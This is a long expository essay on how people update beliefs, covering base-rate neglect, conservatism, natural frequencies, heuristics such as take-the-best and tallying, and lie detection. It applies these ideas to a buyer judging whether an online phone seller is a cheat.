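The early results were fairly encouraging. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that in 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and likened the mind to an intuitive statistician. The main fault researchers had found was conservatism, which means changing a probability in the right direction but not far enough. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the example of two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. You pick a bag at random and draw chips from it, putting each one back, and get eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that you hold the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue one divides them by 7/3. You drew four more red chips than blue, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%.

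In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described what looked like the opposite fault. They told participants that a panel had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. All the participants then read descriptions supposedly picked at random and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer.

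This design works even though nobody knows how much a description reveals. If a description's likelihood ratio is r, the odds that the person is an engineer should be 7/3 × r for participants who heard about 70 engineers and 3/7 × r for those who heard about 30. Whatever r is, the higher odds should be (7/3)², or 5.44, times the lower. If participants who heard about 30 engineers say 50%, those who heard about 70 should say 84%. A year later Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reported that both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. They thought people were judging by representativeness, meaning how closely the person resembled a typical engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the group.

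Kahneman and Tversky's taxicab problem gives people all the numbers they need to work out the answer. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was blue. The court tested the witness in similar conditions, and they identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, this witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the chance that the cab was blue is 12/29, or 41%. Many people answer 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and gives the base rate no weight. Giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires is called base-rate neglect.

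Evidence of conservatism came mostly from problems about bags and urns, while evidence of base-rate neglect came mostly from stories. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analysed data from 1988 in which the same 48 people solved both kinds of problem. When the evidence was a single ball or witness, the correct answer averaged 38%. The participants' average was between 38% and 44% for the urn problems and between 60% and 77% for the stories, which were about cabs. Kopp concluded that urn problems draw attention to the base rate, and stories to the evidence.

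The urn averages look impressively accurate, but an average of 38% doesn't mean that anybody answered 38%.

### Answers that cluster

In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) looked at individual answers. They gave people recruited online the same problem in two forms, with a bonus for getting within five percentage points of the right answer. In one form, a computer picks urn A with a 25% chance or urn B with a 75% chance, then draws a green ball. Urn A has 80% green balls and urn B has 20%. In the other form, 25% of a city's cabs are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says a green cab caused an accident. In both forms, prior odds of 1 to 3 and a likelihood ratio of 4 give odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance, that the ball came from urn A or that the cab was green.

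Many people answered the urn problem with 25%, repeating the base rate, or 80%, repeating the likelihood, and others said 50%. Very few combined the two numbers, so the average answer of 52% only looks like mild conservatism. In the cab version, many more people answered 80% or close to it, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people solved both versions, much of the shift came from those who repeated the base rate for urns and the witness's accuracy for cabs. So whether a person neglects the base rate depends partly on the problem.

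Bordalo and colleagues explain this by selective attention. They think people simplify a problem by focusing on its most salient features and ignoring the rest, as someone looking at the duck-rabbit drawing sees one animal at a time. One source of salience is contrast, or how sharply a feature favours one possibility over the other. They calculate it as the difference between the numbers for the two possibilities, divided by their sum.

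| What the person attends to | Urn A against urn B | Answer for urn A | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which urn the computer picked | 25% against 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| The colour of the ball | 80% against 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both | 20% against 15% | 57% | 0.14 |
| Neither | no difference | 50% | 0 |

The base rate favours one urn and the ball favours the other, so combining them correctly leaves the two urns almost equally likely, while either number alone looks more decisive.

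The other source of salience is prominence, which is how strongly the wording brings a feature to mind. The urn problem names the urns and describes their contents, while the cab problem describes how often the witness's report matches the truth. When Bordalo and colleagues rewrote the urn problem to say that the ball "matched" the colour of its urn 80% of the time, the ratio of people who answered with the likelihood to people who answered with the base rate rose from 0.8 to 2.2. When they rewrote the cab problem to call the witness very unreliable and right "only" about 80% of the time, more people answered with the base rate, although the numbers were the same.

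With a base rate of 15%, they also raised the share of green balls in urn A, and of blue balls in urn B, from 70% to 90%. This raises the correct answer under Bayes' rule from 29% to 61%. The share of participants who repeated the likelihood rose from 15.5% to 22.8%, and the share who repeated the base rate fell from 32.8% to 23.4%. Only about a tenth of participants were near the correct answer in either version.

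Extra evidence did little to improve people's answers. A second green ball should raise the probability of urn A from 57% to 84%, but the average answer hardly changed. Five green balls and four blue ones provide exactly the same evidence as one green ball, because four of each colour cancel out. Yet 39.8% of people gave the base rate as their answer after that mixed sample, compared with 26.5% after a single green ball. A buyer might ignore a seller's mixed reviews in the same way.

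The link between attention and answers is the weaker part of the evidence. Participants reported what they had attended to only after answering, so some may have chosen whatever fitted their answer. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that people's own descriptions of their reasoning also predicted their answers. Their theory doesn't explain why some wordings are more prominent than others, so it would be hard to predict responses to a completely new wording. But a fixed tendency to underweight base rates can't explain why the same numbers produced different clusters of answers.

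If the phone buyer thinks this way, the request for a bank transfer will lead to one of two extreme judgements. A buyer who attends only to the 2% of sellers who cheat will be 98% sure that this seller is honest. A buyer who attends only to the request, which cheats make twenty times as often as honest sellers do, will put the chance of honesty at 5%. The correct figure is 71%. The first buyer would pay and the second would refuse, and both would do the same in a market where 5% of sellers cheat.

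### Counting cases

In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people reason badly with percentages because they learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time. They recommended natural frequencies, which are counts made by dividing up one whole population. The phone example uses such counts. Of 1,000 sellers, 12 are cheats who ask for a bank transfer and about 29 are honest sellers who also ask for one, so about 29 of the 41 who ask are honest.

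With percentages, you have to multiply each likelihood by its base rate before you add and divide. Natural frequencies already include the base rate, so you can skip the multiplication.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that this format raised the share of Bayesian answers from 16% to 46%. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs estimated a smaller but still large gain, with the share of people solving such problems correctly rising from about 4% to about 24%.

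Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think people evolved to handle them. Others, including Steven Sloman and his colleagues, found that percentages work about as well if the text makes clear which group is part of which. Kopp's participants did no better with relative frequencies, which fits this view, because saying that a witness is right 80 times out of 100 still leaves the base rate as a separate number.

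Giving people frequencies also doesn't make them consider both possibilities. Bordalo and colleagues described the urn problem in frequencies, with 20% of all balls green and in urn A, and 15% green and in urn B. When participants were asked how likely it was that the ball came from A as opposed to B, answers close to 57% became much more common. When they were asked only how likely it was that the ball came from A, the most common answer was 20%. People who gave this answer counted the green balls in A but didn't compare them with those in B, so they judged A less likely than its base rate of 25%, even though the green ball was evidence for A.

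This mistake is easy to make with sellers. A buyer who reads that 12 sellers in 1,000 are cheats who ask for bank transfers might conclude that a seller who asks for one has a 1.2% chance of being a cheat. The chance is 12 out of 41, or 29%, because only 41 of the 1,000 sellers ask. A platform warning its users should therefore give both the number of cheats who ask and the number of honest sellers who ask.

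People can neglect base rates even when they gather the counts themselves. *Seeing is Believing* (Welsh and Navarro, 2007) cites several researchers who let people observe the cases directly and still found base-rate neglect, and others who found something similar in pigeons.

### When a base rate deserves less weight

The decision researcher Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that psychologists had exaggerated the base-rate fallacy. In his reading of the experiments, including the one with lawyers and engineers, people almost always gave base rates some weight, and gave them more when they had learned the rates from experience or had reason to think them reliable. He also objected to treating Bayes' rule as the standard without checking that its assumptions held. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date, so people may reasonably hesitate to apply them.

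The 15% base rate in the taxicab problem may be the wrong one. It is the share of blue cabs in the city, but the relevant population is cabs that hit people at night in that part of town, and blue cabs might be more common among them. Tversky and Kahneman tried another version in which the companies were about the same size but one had 85% of the accidents. People neglected that base rate much less. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to prominence, because the wording ties the base rate directly to the question. But cabs in accidents are also a better comparison group than all cabs in the city, so a careful reasoner would give that base rate more weight too.

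Welsh and Navarro tested directly whether people adjust for the quality of a base rate. Their participants imagined surveying an alien planet, for instance to find out what share of its predators threatened humans. They received an earlier sample, which supplied the base rate, and a smaller new one that pointed the other way. Sometimes the earlier sample was recent, local and the participant's own work. Sometimes it was old, came from a distant place and was somebody else's. If r₀ and n₀ are the rate and size of the earlier sample, and r₁ and n₁ those of the new one, the model for a participant's estimate is

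(t × n₀ × r₀ + n₁ × r₁) / (t × n₀ + n₁)

Here t is the weight of an old observation relative to a new one. Suppose 5 of 20 predators in the earlier sample were dangerous, and 3 of 4 in the new sample were. If t is 1, the estimate is 8/24, or 33%. If t is 1/4, the 20 earlier observations count as five, and the estimate is 4.25/9, or 47%.

Participants gave an observation from the trustworthy sample about as much weight as a new one, or slightly more. They gave an observation from the untrustworthy sample about a quarter as much weight. In a second experiment, a distant location alone reduced the weight of the earlier sample to about a third. Age alone reduced it to a little over 60%, as did the sample coming from somebody else.

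Giving a base rate less weight is equivalent to building a beta prior from fewer imagined sales. A buyer who reads in a newspaper that 95% of online sales a few years ago went well might start with 5 imagined sales instead of 20. The prior's average stays at 95%, but the seller's own record will change the buyer's mind sooner.

The experiment had only 20 participants, and the main analysis used 14 of them. Each person saw both kinds of sample, so the difference was hard to miss. Welsh and Navarro can't say whether a quarter was the right discount, because that depends on how much rates vary between places and over time. But participants were clearly wrong to give a sample of 200 far less than ten times the weight of a sample of 20.

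Reasonable distrust is therefore a good explanation for some base-rate neglect outside the laboratory, where figures are often out of date or describe the wrong population. It doesn't explain the urn results well, because participants had no obvious reason to believe the experimenters about the balls but doubt them when they said the computer picked urn A a quarter of the time. It also doesn't explain why people's answers changed when the question didn't mention urn B.

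### Distrusting the evidence

People may also accept the base rate and doubt the evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give a mathematical account of someone who suspects that a source doesn't work as advertised. Let τ be the person's trust in the stated account of the source, between 0 and 1. The person then applies Bayes' rule as usual, but puts the chance of each signal at

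τ × (chance on the stated account) + (1 − τ) × (chance on the suspected account)

Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time in a city where 25% of cabs are green, and τ is 1/2. Someone who suspects that the witness is only guessing, and so is right half the time, will use an accuracy of 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. When the witness reports a green cab, this person's probability rises from 25% to 38%, instead of the 57% that an accuracy of 80% would give, which looks like conservatism. Someone who suspects that the witness never makes mistakes will use 90% and arrive at 75%, which looks like base-rate neglect. Both people have applied Bayes' rule correctly, given their suspicions.

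Noor and Yang prove that the direction of the bias depends on what the person suspects, while the degree of trust affects only its size. If people suspect that the source is uninformative, they are conservative about every signal. If they suspect that it is more accurate than stated, their beliefs move towards the middle on average, as they do when people underuse base rates.

Distrust of this kind also has an effect that Bayes' rule alone doesn't allow. If you trust a source completely, only the likelihood ratio matters, but if you have doubts, how rare the message is also matters. Noor and Yang give the example of a text from a sibling's number asking for money. Suppose one sibling often texts and would send such a message with a probability of 50% if in need and 5% if not. For another, who hardly ever texts, the probabilities are 0.5% and 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is 10 for both. Now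 add a one-in-a-thousand chance that a scammer controls the number and would send the message regardless. If you thought there was a 20% chance that the sibling was in need, the message raises it to 71% for the sibling who often texts but only to 50% for the other, because a scam is a much better explanation of an unusual message.

Some experiments support this. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 study by Saeed in which people changed their minds less when the signal was rarer, even though its likelihood ratio was the same. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in what they knew about their evidence.

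The theory explains conservatism better than it explains the taxicab answers. To reach 80% in the cab problem from a base rate of 25%, you would have to treat the witness as right 92% of the time, even though a court had found the witness right 80% of the time. People seldom suspect that a source is more reliable than it claims to be, but it is common, and often sensible, to suspect that it is less reliable, especially when the source is a stranger with something to sell.

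### A second base rate

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, proposes that people can neglect two base rates. Base-rate neglect usually means giving too little weight to P(cheat), the share of sellers who cheat. The second base rate is how common the sign itself is, such as P(asks), the share of all sellers who ask for a transfer. This is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and people who fail to divide by it will find a common sign more ominous than it is. Suppose a buyer made 24 purchases from listings with blurry photographs, of which 18 went badly, and 8 from listings with no description, of which 6 went badly. Three-quarters of each went badly, but blurry photographs will seem the worse sign if the buyer compares only the numbers of bad purchases. Psychologists have known since about 1980 that people judge common signs to be better predictors than rare ones that predict equally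 well. They call this the cue-density effect, and Shavit's contribution is to treat it as a counterpart of base-rate neglect.

Shavit's model raises P(cheat) to one power and P(asks) to another, so a person can give too little weight to either one independently of the other. The answers of 20% in the urn experiment fit this model, because those participants multiplied the base rate by the likelihood, 0.25 × 0.80, but didn't divide by 0.35, the overall chance of a green ball.

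Neglecting the second base rate, P(asks), matters when you estimate how dangerous the sign is or compare two sellers who show different signs. It doesn't matter if you ask only whether a seller who wants a transfer is more likely to be honest or a cheat, because P(asks) divides both probabilities and cancels out.

The model's central prediction is that an experimenter could change how much weight people give to one base rate without affecting the other. Shavit says nobody has tested this, so the two kinds of neglect could still be a single tendency.

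### When no one supplies a base rate

Participants in these experiments are given the base rate, whereas a buyer on a marketplace usually has to estimate it. People seem to use their own estimates even less than the base rates they are given.

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, showed people a bag of red and blue chips and asked them to draw a chart of how likely they thought each possible share of red chips was, from 0% to 100%. Participants then saw four red chips and one blue, and drew the chart again. The researchers estimated how much each person's second chart depended on their first, rather than on a flat chart that treats every share as equally likely.

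In the first experiment, about half the participants ignored the prior they had drawn moments earlier, and only 18% gave it full weight. In a later experiment, some participants drew their own prior, while others received the average of the charts drawn in the first experiment. Of those who received a prior, 26% ignored it and 41% gave it full weight, compared with 44% and 23% of those who drew their own. At least about half of each group were also conservative about the chips, and people who ignored their prior were no more or less likely to be conservative.

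Someone who ignores their prior in this way reasons as if they had a uniform one. If a seller has four good ratings and one bad one, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of good sales of 5/7, or 71%. With a prior of Beta(19, 1), for a market where 95% of sales go well, the expected rate is 23/25, or 92%. A buyer who ignores what they know about the market will therefore be too pessimistic about a new seller with one complaint. In a bad market, they would be too optimistic about a newcomer with a few good ratings.

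The participants had no experience of the bag, and the average chart was close to flat, so perhaps they had good reason not to take their own priors seriously. A buyer's sense that most sellers are honest comes from years of shopping and may be harder to set aside. But the results suggest that thinking of a number before looking at a seller isn't enough to make a buyer use it, since the participants had also thought of their own numbers first. A figure from someone else influenced them more, even though it was only the average of other people's guesses.

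People can also abandon a prior after receiving irrelevant information. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues had people investigate a fictional series of thefts with two suspects. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others were details of the investigation that participants knew were equally likely whoever was guilty. After such a detail, many participants reset their estimate to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues had strongly favoured one suspect. The researchers classified 37% of participants as resetting, compared with 22% in an equivalent problem with urns. The figure was 9% when the story stayed the same but a message saying there was no new information replaced the irrelevant clues.

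This need not conflict with the taxicab results, where turning the problem into a story made answers of 50% almost disappear, because the witness's report pointed clearly to one company, while the irrelevant clues pointed to neither suspect. A long message from a seller about moving house or buying the wrong model is more like those clues if honest and dishonest sellers are equally likely to write it. A buyer who was 90% sure of the seller before reading it should still be 90% sure afterwards. A buyer who drops to 50% will be below the break-even probability for the phone and will turn down a good deal.

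## Simple rules in place of calculation

Some simple rules work well even though they ignore most of the evidence. Others do not: answering the taxicab problem by repeating the witness's accuracy ignores the base rate and gives a poor answer. Since the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have collected rules of this kind, called heuristics, and compared them with full calculations on real data. The heuristics have sometimes done better.

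### Two sellers and four cues

Suppose two sellers offer the same phone for £200, and both want the money before they post it. Seller A has had an account for years. Seller B opened one last month, but B's photograph shows the phone switched on, B answered a question about the battery, and B trades under the name of a shop the buyer has heard of. Seller A offers none of these three signs.

| Cue | Honest sellers who have it | Cheats who have it | Points if present | Points if absent | Who has it |
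|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account over a year old | 80% | 20% | +2 | −2 | A |
| Photograph of the phone switched on | 67% | 33% | +1 | −1 | B |
| Answer about the battery | 67% | 33% | +1 | −1 | B |
| Familiar name | 20% | 10% | +1 | −0.17 | B |

The simplest rule is tallying. The buyer counts the cues in favour of each seller, finds three for B and one for A, and chooses B.

Take-the-best bases the choice on a single cue. The buyer ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue gives the right choice when the two options differ on it. In pairs of one honest seller and one cheat, only the honest seller has an old account 64% of the time, and only the cheat has one 4% of the time. The validity of account age is therefore 64/68, or 94%. The same calculation gives 80% for the photograph and the battery answer, and 69% for the name. The buyer checks account age first, finds that the sellers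 differ on it, and chooses A without looking at the other cues.

The recognition heuristic is to choose the option you have heard of when you have heard of only one. If you recognise only seller B's name, you would choose B, although a cheat can open a new account under a well-known shop's name.

A fast-and-frugal tree assesses one seller at a time through a short series of yes/no questions, each of which can lead to a decision. On a lenient tree, the buyer pays if the account is over a year old, and otherwise pays only if the photograph shows the phone switched on. On a strict tree, the buyer walks away if the account is a year old or less, and otherwise pays only if the photograph shows the phone switched on. Both sellers pass the lenient tree and fail the strict one, because each has only one of the two signs.

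A Bayesian buyer adds up the points in the table. The points are base-2 logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so each point gained doubles the odds of honesty and each point lost halves them. Seller A scores 2 − 1 − 1 − 0.17 = −0.17, and B scores −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. In a bad market where one seller in five cheats, the prior odds of honesty are 4 to 1. They become 3.6 to 1 for A and 8 to 1 for B, which are probabilities of 78% and 89%. The Bayesian buyer chooses B, as does the buyer who tallies.

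A small change in the figures would reverse this. If 90% of honest sellers and 10% of cheats had old accounts, A would score 1 and B −0.17, and take-the-best would be right. Take-the-best always gives the same answer as the sum if each cue outweighs all later cues combined, and tallying always does if all cues have equal weight.

The sum also assumes that the cues are independent among honest sellers and among cheats. If the sellers who photograph the phone switched on are the same ones who answer questions, the buyer has counted one piece of evidence twice. Counting it once gives A 0.83 points and B none.

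### How a simple rule can win

Buyers don't have a table like this. They would have to estimate its percentages from past purchases, and small samples give bad estimates. Suppose someone has bought from ten sellers, two of them cheats. There is a 44% chance that neither cheat showed a phone switched on. If so, a buyer who relied only on that record would treat every photograph of a switched-on phone as proof of honesty.

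Overfitting means treating the accidents of past cases as if they were part of the pattern. Statisticians divide a method's avoidable errors into bias and variance. Bias is error that comes from the method's fixed assumptions, such as tallying's assumption that all cues matter equally. Variance is error that comes from the method's estimates changing with the sample. Tallying has a lot of bias and little variance, and a method that estimates a weight for every cue has the reverse. With few past cases, variance causes more error than bias.

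In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) used the sale prices of 22 houses to compare take-the-best with linear regression. Each method had to judge which of two houses had sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and the age of the house. Regression fits weights to all the cues at once and allows for overlap between them. Take-the-best did better on the remaining pairs after learning from 20 of the 231 possible pairs, but regression did better after learning from 100.

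Gigerenzer uses the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where someone does better with less information. In a 2009 article, he and Henry Brighton concluded that complex strategies would not help people in such cases even if thinking took no time or effort.

Recognition can produce a similar effect. Suppose there are ten shops, and when a shopper has heard of only one of two shops, that one is the more reliable 80% of the time. When the shopper has heard of both, other knowledge picks the more reliable one only 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of all ten will be right about 60% of the 45 possible pairs. Someone who has heard of five can use recognition on 25 pairs, other knowledge on ten and guesswork on the last ten, and should get 20 + 6 + 5 = 31 right, or 69%. This works only if something makes reliable shops better known, and it would fail if people mostly heard about shops that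 cheat them.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics often beat regression, but they attribute this to regression's lack of a prior, not to any benefit from ignoring information.

Their proof for tallying starts from ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Ridge regression instead minimises

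sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights

The second term pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly as θ grows. In Bayesian terms, it represents a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero. If η is the standard deviation of that prior and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, then θ = σ²/η², so a narrower prior pulls the weights more strongly. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person knows whether each cue is favourable or unfavourable, so an old account can never count against a seller.

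They then let η shrink towards zero. The weights shrink too, and become equal. Each weight's expected value, divided by η, approaches √(2/π), or about 0.8, whatever the data. The tiny size of the weights doesn't affect a choice between two options, because that depends only on which one the weighted sum favours. With equal weights, the sum is just a count of cues. Tallying is therefore Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. In terms of the beta prior, it is like adding so many imagined sales that no real ones can change the estimate.

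The proof for take-the-best uses a second model, whose prior suppresses only the data's information about overlap between cues. When the prior is infinitely strong, a cue with validity v has weight 2v − 1. For the two sellers, the weights are 0.88 for account age, 0.6 each for the photograph and the battery answer, and 0.38 for the name. A buyer who follows the cue with the largest weight among those that differ is using take-the-best. A buyer who counts every cue equally is tallying. The equivalence for take-the-best seems weaker than the first, because the prior determines the weights but not the rule of following only the largest.

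Both proofs place a heuristic at one end of a scale and regression at the other, with priors of intermediate strength in between. Parpart and colleagues tested priors across this scale on 20 datasets that Gigerenzer's group had used to show the strength of heuristics, covering subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. Intermediate priors beat tallying on all 20, whether the models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. The less-is-more effects also appeared with 10 or 20 training cases, when tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 datasets and take-the-best beat it on 18.

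When the researchers gave every model the direction of each cue in advance, regression beat tallying. Much of tallying's advantage had therefore come from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong. A phone buyer is unlikely to make that mistake, since few people would see an old account as a bad sign.

The datasets did not involve trust. The best strength for the prior varied between them, and the researchers found it by trying 21 strengths and comparing the results. A buyer would have to find a good strength for their own market. Still, the result undermines the strong claim that throwing information away is better than using it carefully. A sensible buyer with little experience would start by giving the cues roughly equal weight, and let the weights differ more as purchases accumulate.

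### Paying for thought

Parpart and colleagues deliberately leave out the effort of calculating, but Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths include it in an approach called resource rationality. As *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) summarises it, people should use heuristics when further computation would gain them little for the effort it takes, and should choose the heuristics that come closest to the Bayesian answer for the least effort.

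Choosing A instead of B lowers the chance that the seller is honest by about 11 percentage points. The buyer gains £100 from an honest seller and loses £200 to a cheat, so the mistake costs about £33 on average, enough to justify a few minutes of arithmetic. If the sellers were offering a £5 phone case worth £7.50, the same mistake would cost about 80p.

Gathering and combining more than about four pieces of information can take quite a lot of mental effort, even when all of it is in plain view, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Heuristic Mind*. The two sellers already differ on four cues, before the buyer has thought about price or base rates.

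Gigerenzer regards limited brainpower as the weakest argument for heuristics because, as Collins quotes him in *The power of heuristics*, nobody knows how complex a calculation the brain can manage. Some of the brain's control of movement seems to involve Bayesian estimation. Gigerenzer thinks the stronger argument is that simple rules predict well. The experiments on 20 datasets make that argument look weaker, so the effort of thinking becomes a more important reason to use heuristics.

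People can also make the choices Bayes' rule recommends without calculating a probability. In *Bayesian probability estimates are not necessary to make choices satisfying Bayes' rule* (Domurat, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2015), people learned how two features went together from a set of pictures, then chose the option with the better chance. Most choices agreed with Bayes' rule. When a second group explained their reasoning, many described an easier method that always gives the right choice. Similarly, a buyer could remember how purchases went with sellers who asked for a transfer, instead of combining a base rate with a likelihood.

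In computer simulations, Domurat and colleagues found that even fallacious rules, such as considering only the evidence, led to the right choice reasonably often for some base rates and likelihood ratios. When a phone buyer is asked for a transfer, considering only the base rate leads to the right choice in the 2% market, while considering only the request does so in the 5% market.

A recent paper, *The ABC of heuristics*, tries to explain why a Bayesian would use a heuristic by treating rules of thumb as approximate Bayesian computation. Someone judging a seller imagines how honest sellers and cheats behave, then compares a simple summary of each, such as the number of good signs, with what this seller has done. They can do this without calculating likelihoods. In an experiment on cause and effect, a model of this kind based on simple counts matched people's judgements at least as well as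 a full Bayesian model did.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, considers a person who doesn't know how reliable their own evidence is. He proves that if this uncertainty is wide enough, the person should stop after a limited number of good cues, and that under a further condition the result is identical to take-the-best. The proof assumes that each extra cue commits the person more firmly to a view of their own reliability, and that they are penalised for this commitment. Ordinary Bayesian calculation has no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't contradict the finding that well-weighted information helps. Bogdan tested the theory on language models, not people. Longer reasoning made their answers worse on questions with high uncertainty of this kind, except in the two weakest models.

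### Believing what you are told

The most common rule about trust is probably to believe people. Philosophers have defended it as an entitlement, but the communication researcher Timothy Levine defends it for its accuracy. In his truth-default theory, people believe what they hear without considering that it might be false, until something makes them suspicious. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that this is good because communication couldn't function without it and most people are honest most of the time. He once saw it as lazy thinking, but now thinks it leads people to the right conclusion more often than not.

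The alternative is to judge each statement individually, and people are bad at that. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined studies in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

Hee Sun Park and Levine worked out what such figures imply when lies are rarer or more common than truths. If h is the share of statements that are honest, then

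accuracy = h × (share of truths judged correctly) + (1 − h) × (share of lies judged correctly)

If people judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly, their overall accuracy depends on h, the share of statements that are honest. When half the statements are honest, accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. When 90% are honest, it is 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 60%. Someone who believes everything is right only about the honest statements, so their accuracy is h.

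| Honest statements | Accuracy of judging each one | Accuracy of believing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |

Believing everyone is more accurate than judging each statement when more than about 55% of statements are honest, and disbelieving everyone is more accurate when fewer than about 46% are. Judging each statement is the most accurate of the three only between those figures. Three experiments in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, confirmed that the accuracy of people's judgements rises in a straight line with the share of honest messages.

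A buyer's impression of a seller is therefore weak evidence. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 61/53, or 1.15, if the seller seems honest, and 39/47, or 0.83, if the seller seems to be lying. If the seller seemed to be lying, the phone buyer at 71% after the request for a transfer would fall only to 67%, which is still just about break-even. Levine explains in *Deception and Deception Detection* that some people look honest and others don't, and that this has little to do with whether they are.

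The rule fails where lies are common, and an average rate of lying doesn't show where that is. *A few prolific liars in Japan* cites diary studies in which American students told about two lies a day and other people about one. Truth-default theorists reply that most people lie rarely and a few lie a lot. A buyer on a marketplace is more likely to meet one of those few, because one cheat can post a hundred listings.

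Truth-default theory allows for suspicion, but suspicion may not arise easily. In Levine's first experiment, even people whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still believed what they were told more often than not. He says he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data.

Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account offers a Bayesian explanation of the same behaviour. People weigh each piece of information by how much they think it reveals, and rely on what is generally true of the situation when they have nothing better. They usually believe others because others are usually honest. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, agree that the two accounts predict much the same behaviour but disagree about how people arrive at it. In Street's account, people use the same process to judge a statement a lie as to judge it true, whereas in Levine's, belief is passive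 and disbelief needs a trigger. The difference could matter in a market full of cheats, where a Bayesian buyer who knew the market would start out doubtful, while a truth-default buyer would need something to prompt the doubt.

### Judging by one good cue

If people judge honesty badly because they attend to too many useless signs, a rule like take-the-best might help. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge statements only by how detailed they were. In one set of statements, students described what they had been doing on campus, but half were lying because they had just staged the theft of an exam.

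Participants who could use any cue did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Those who rated only how detailed the statements were gave clearly higher ratings to the true ones. In two later studies, people who used detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who rated detail and three other cues. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and believed those who scored at least six out of ten for detail. The interviewers were right about 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars.

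The choice of cue mattered a great deal. People who rated how much a speaker looked away, which many believe is a sign of lying, could barely tell liars from truth-tellers.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who rated detail and had an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, against 64% for those who used several cues. Those who rated detail without this rule were right 62% of the time. Some of the original benefit may therefore have come from the clear cut-off rather than from using fewer cues.

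Detail can also mislead. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers who watched a lying interviewee caught the lie 43% of the time without instructions but 23% when told to look for detail. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake may add details on purpose. A dishonest seller can copy a full description from an honest listing in seconds.

### Refusing every unsolicited offer

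"An unsolicited offer is always a scam" is the opposite rule. It works like a prior probability close to 1 that the sender is a fraudster. If one unsolicited offer in a thousand is genuine, the prior odds that a given offer is genuine are 1 to 999. An impressive letterhead and a working website might together have a likelihood ratio of 100, which is far stronger than most evidence, but they would raise the probability that the offer is genuine only to 9%. The recipient therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring such evidence.

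Such an extreme base rate is plausible because fraudsters send so many messages. If one fraudster writes to 100,000 people while 1,000 honest strangers each write to one, 99% of the messages are fraudulent, although almost all the senders are honest.

The rule also protects people from a mistake that a careful calculator might make. Suppose a stranger offers £10 million in return for a £1,000 fee. Paying breaks even if the offer has a 0.01% chance of being genuine, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would calculate an average gain of about £9,000. The error is to hold the probability fixed as the promised sum grows. A fraudster can promise any amount because he won't have to pay it, so a bigger promise should make the offer less credible. A person who follows the rule doesn't consider the sum, so it can't tempt them.

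"Always" literally means a prior of exactly one, which no evidence could change. But a bank may ring about a real fraud, or a solicitor may write about a real inheritance, and someone who hung up on the bank and did nothing more could lose their savings. A better rule is to end the call and ring the number printed on the bank card. A fraudster can hardly arrange for the bank to confirm the story, so its confirmation could have a likelihood ratio in the thousands, enough to overcome even a strong prior that the call is a fraud.

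The rule also doesn't protect against the purchase scam. The phone buyer searched for a phone and found the seller's listing, so the offer wasn't unsolicited. A person who thinks of fraud as something that arrives uninvited may be less careful with a seller they found themselves.

### Choosing which mistake to make

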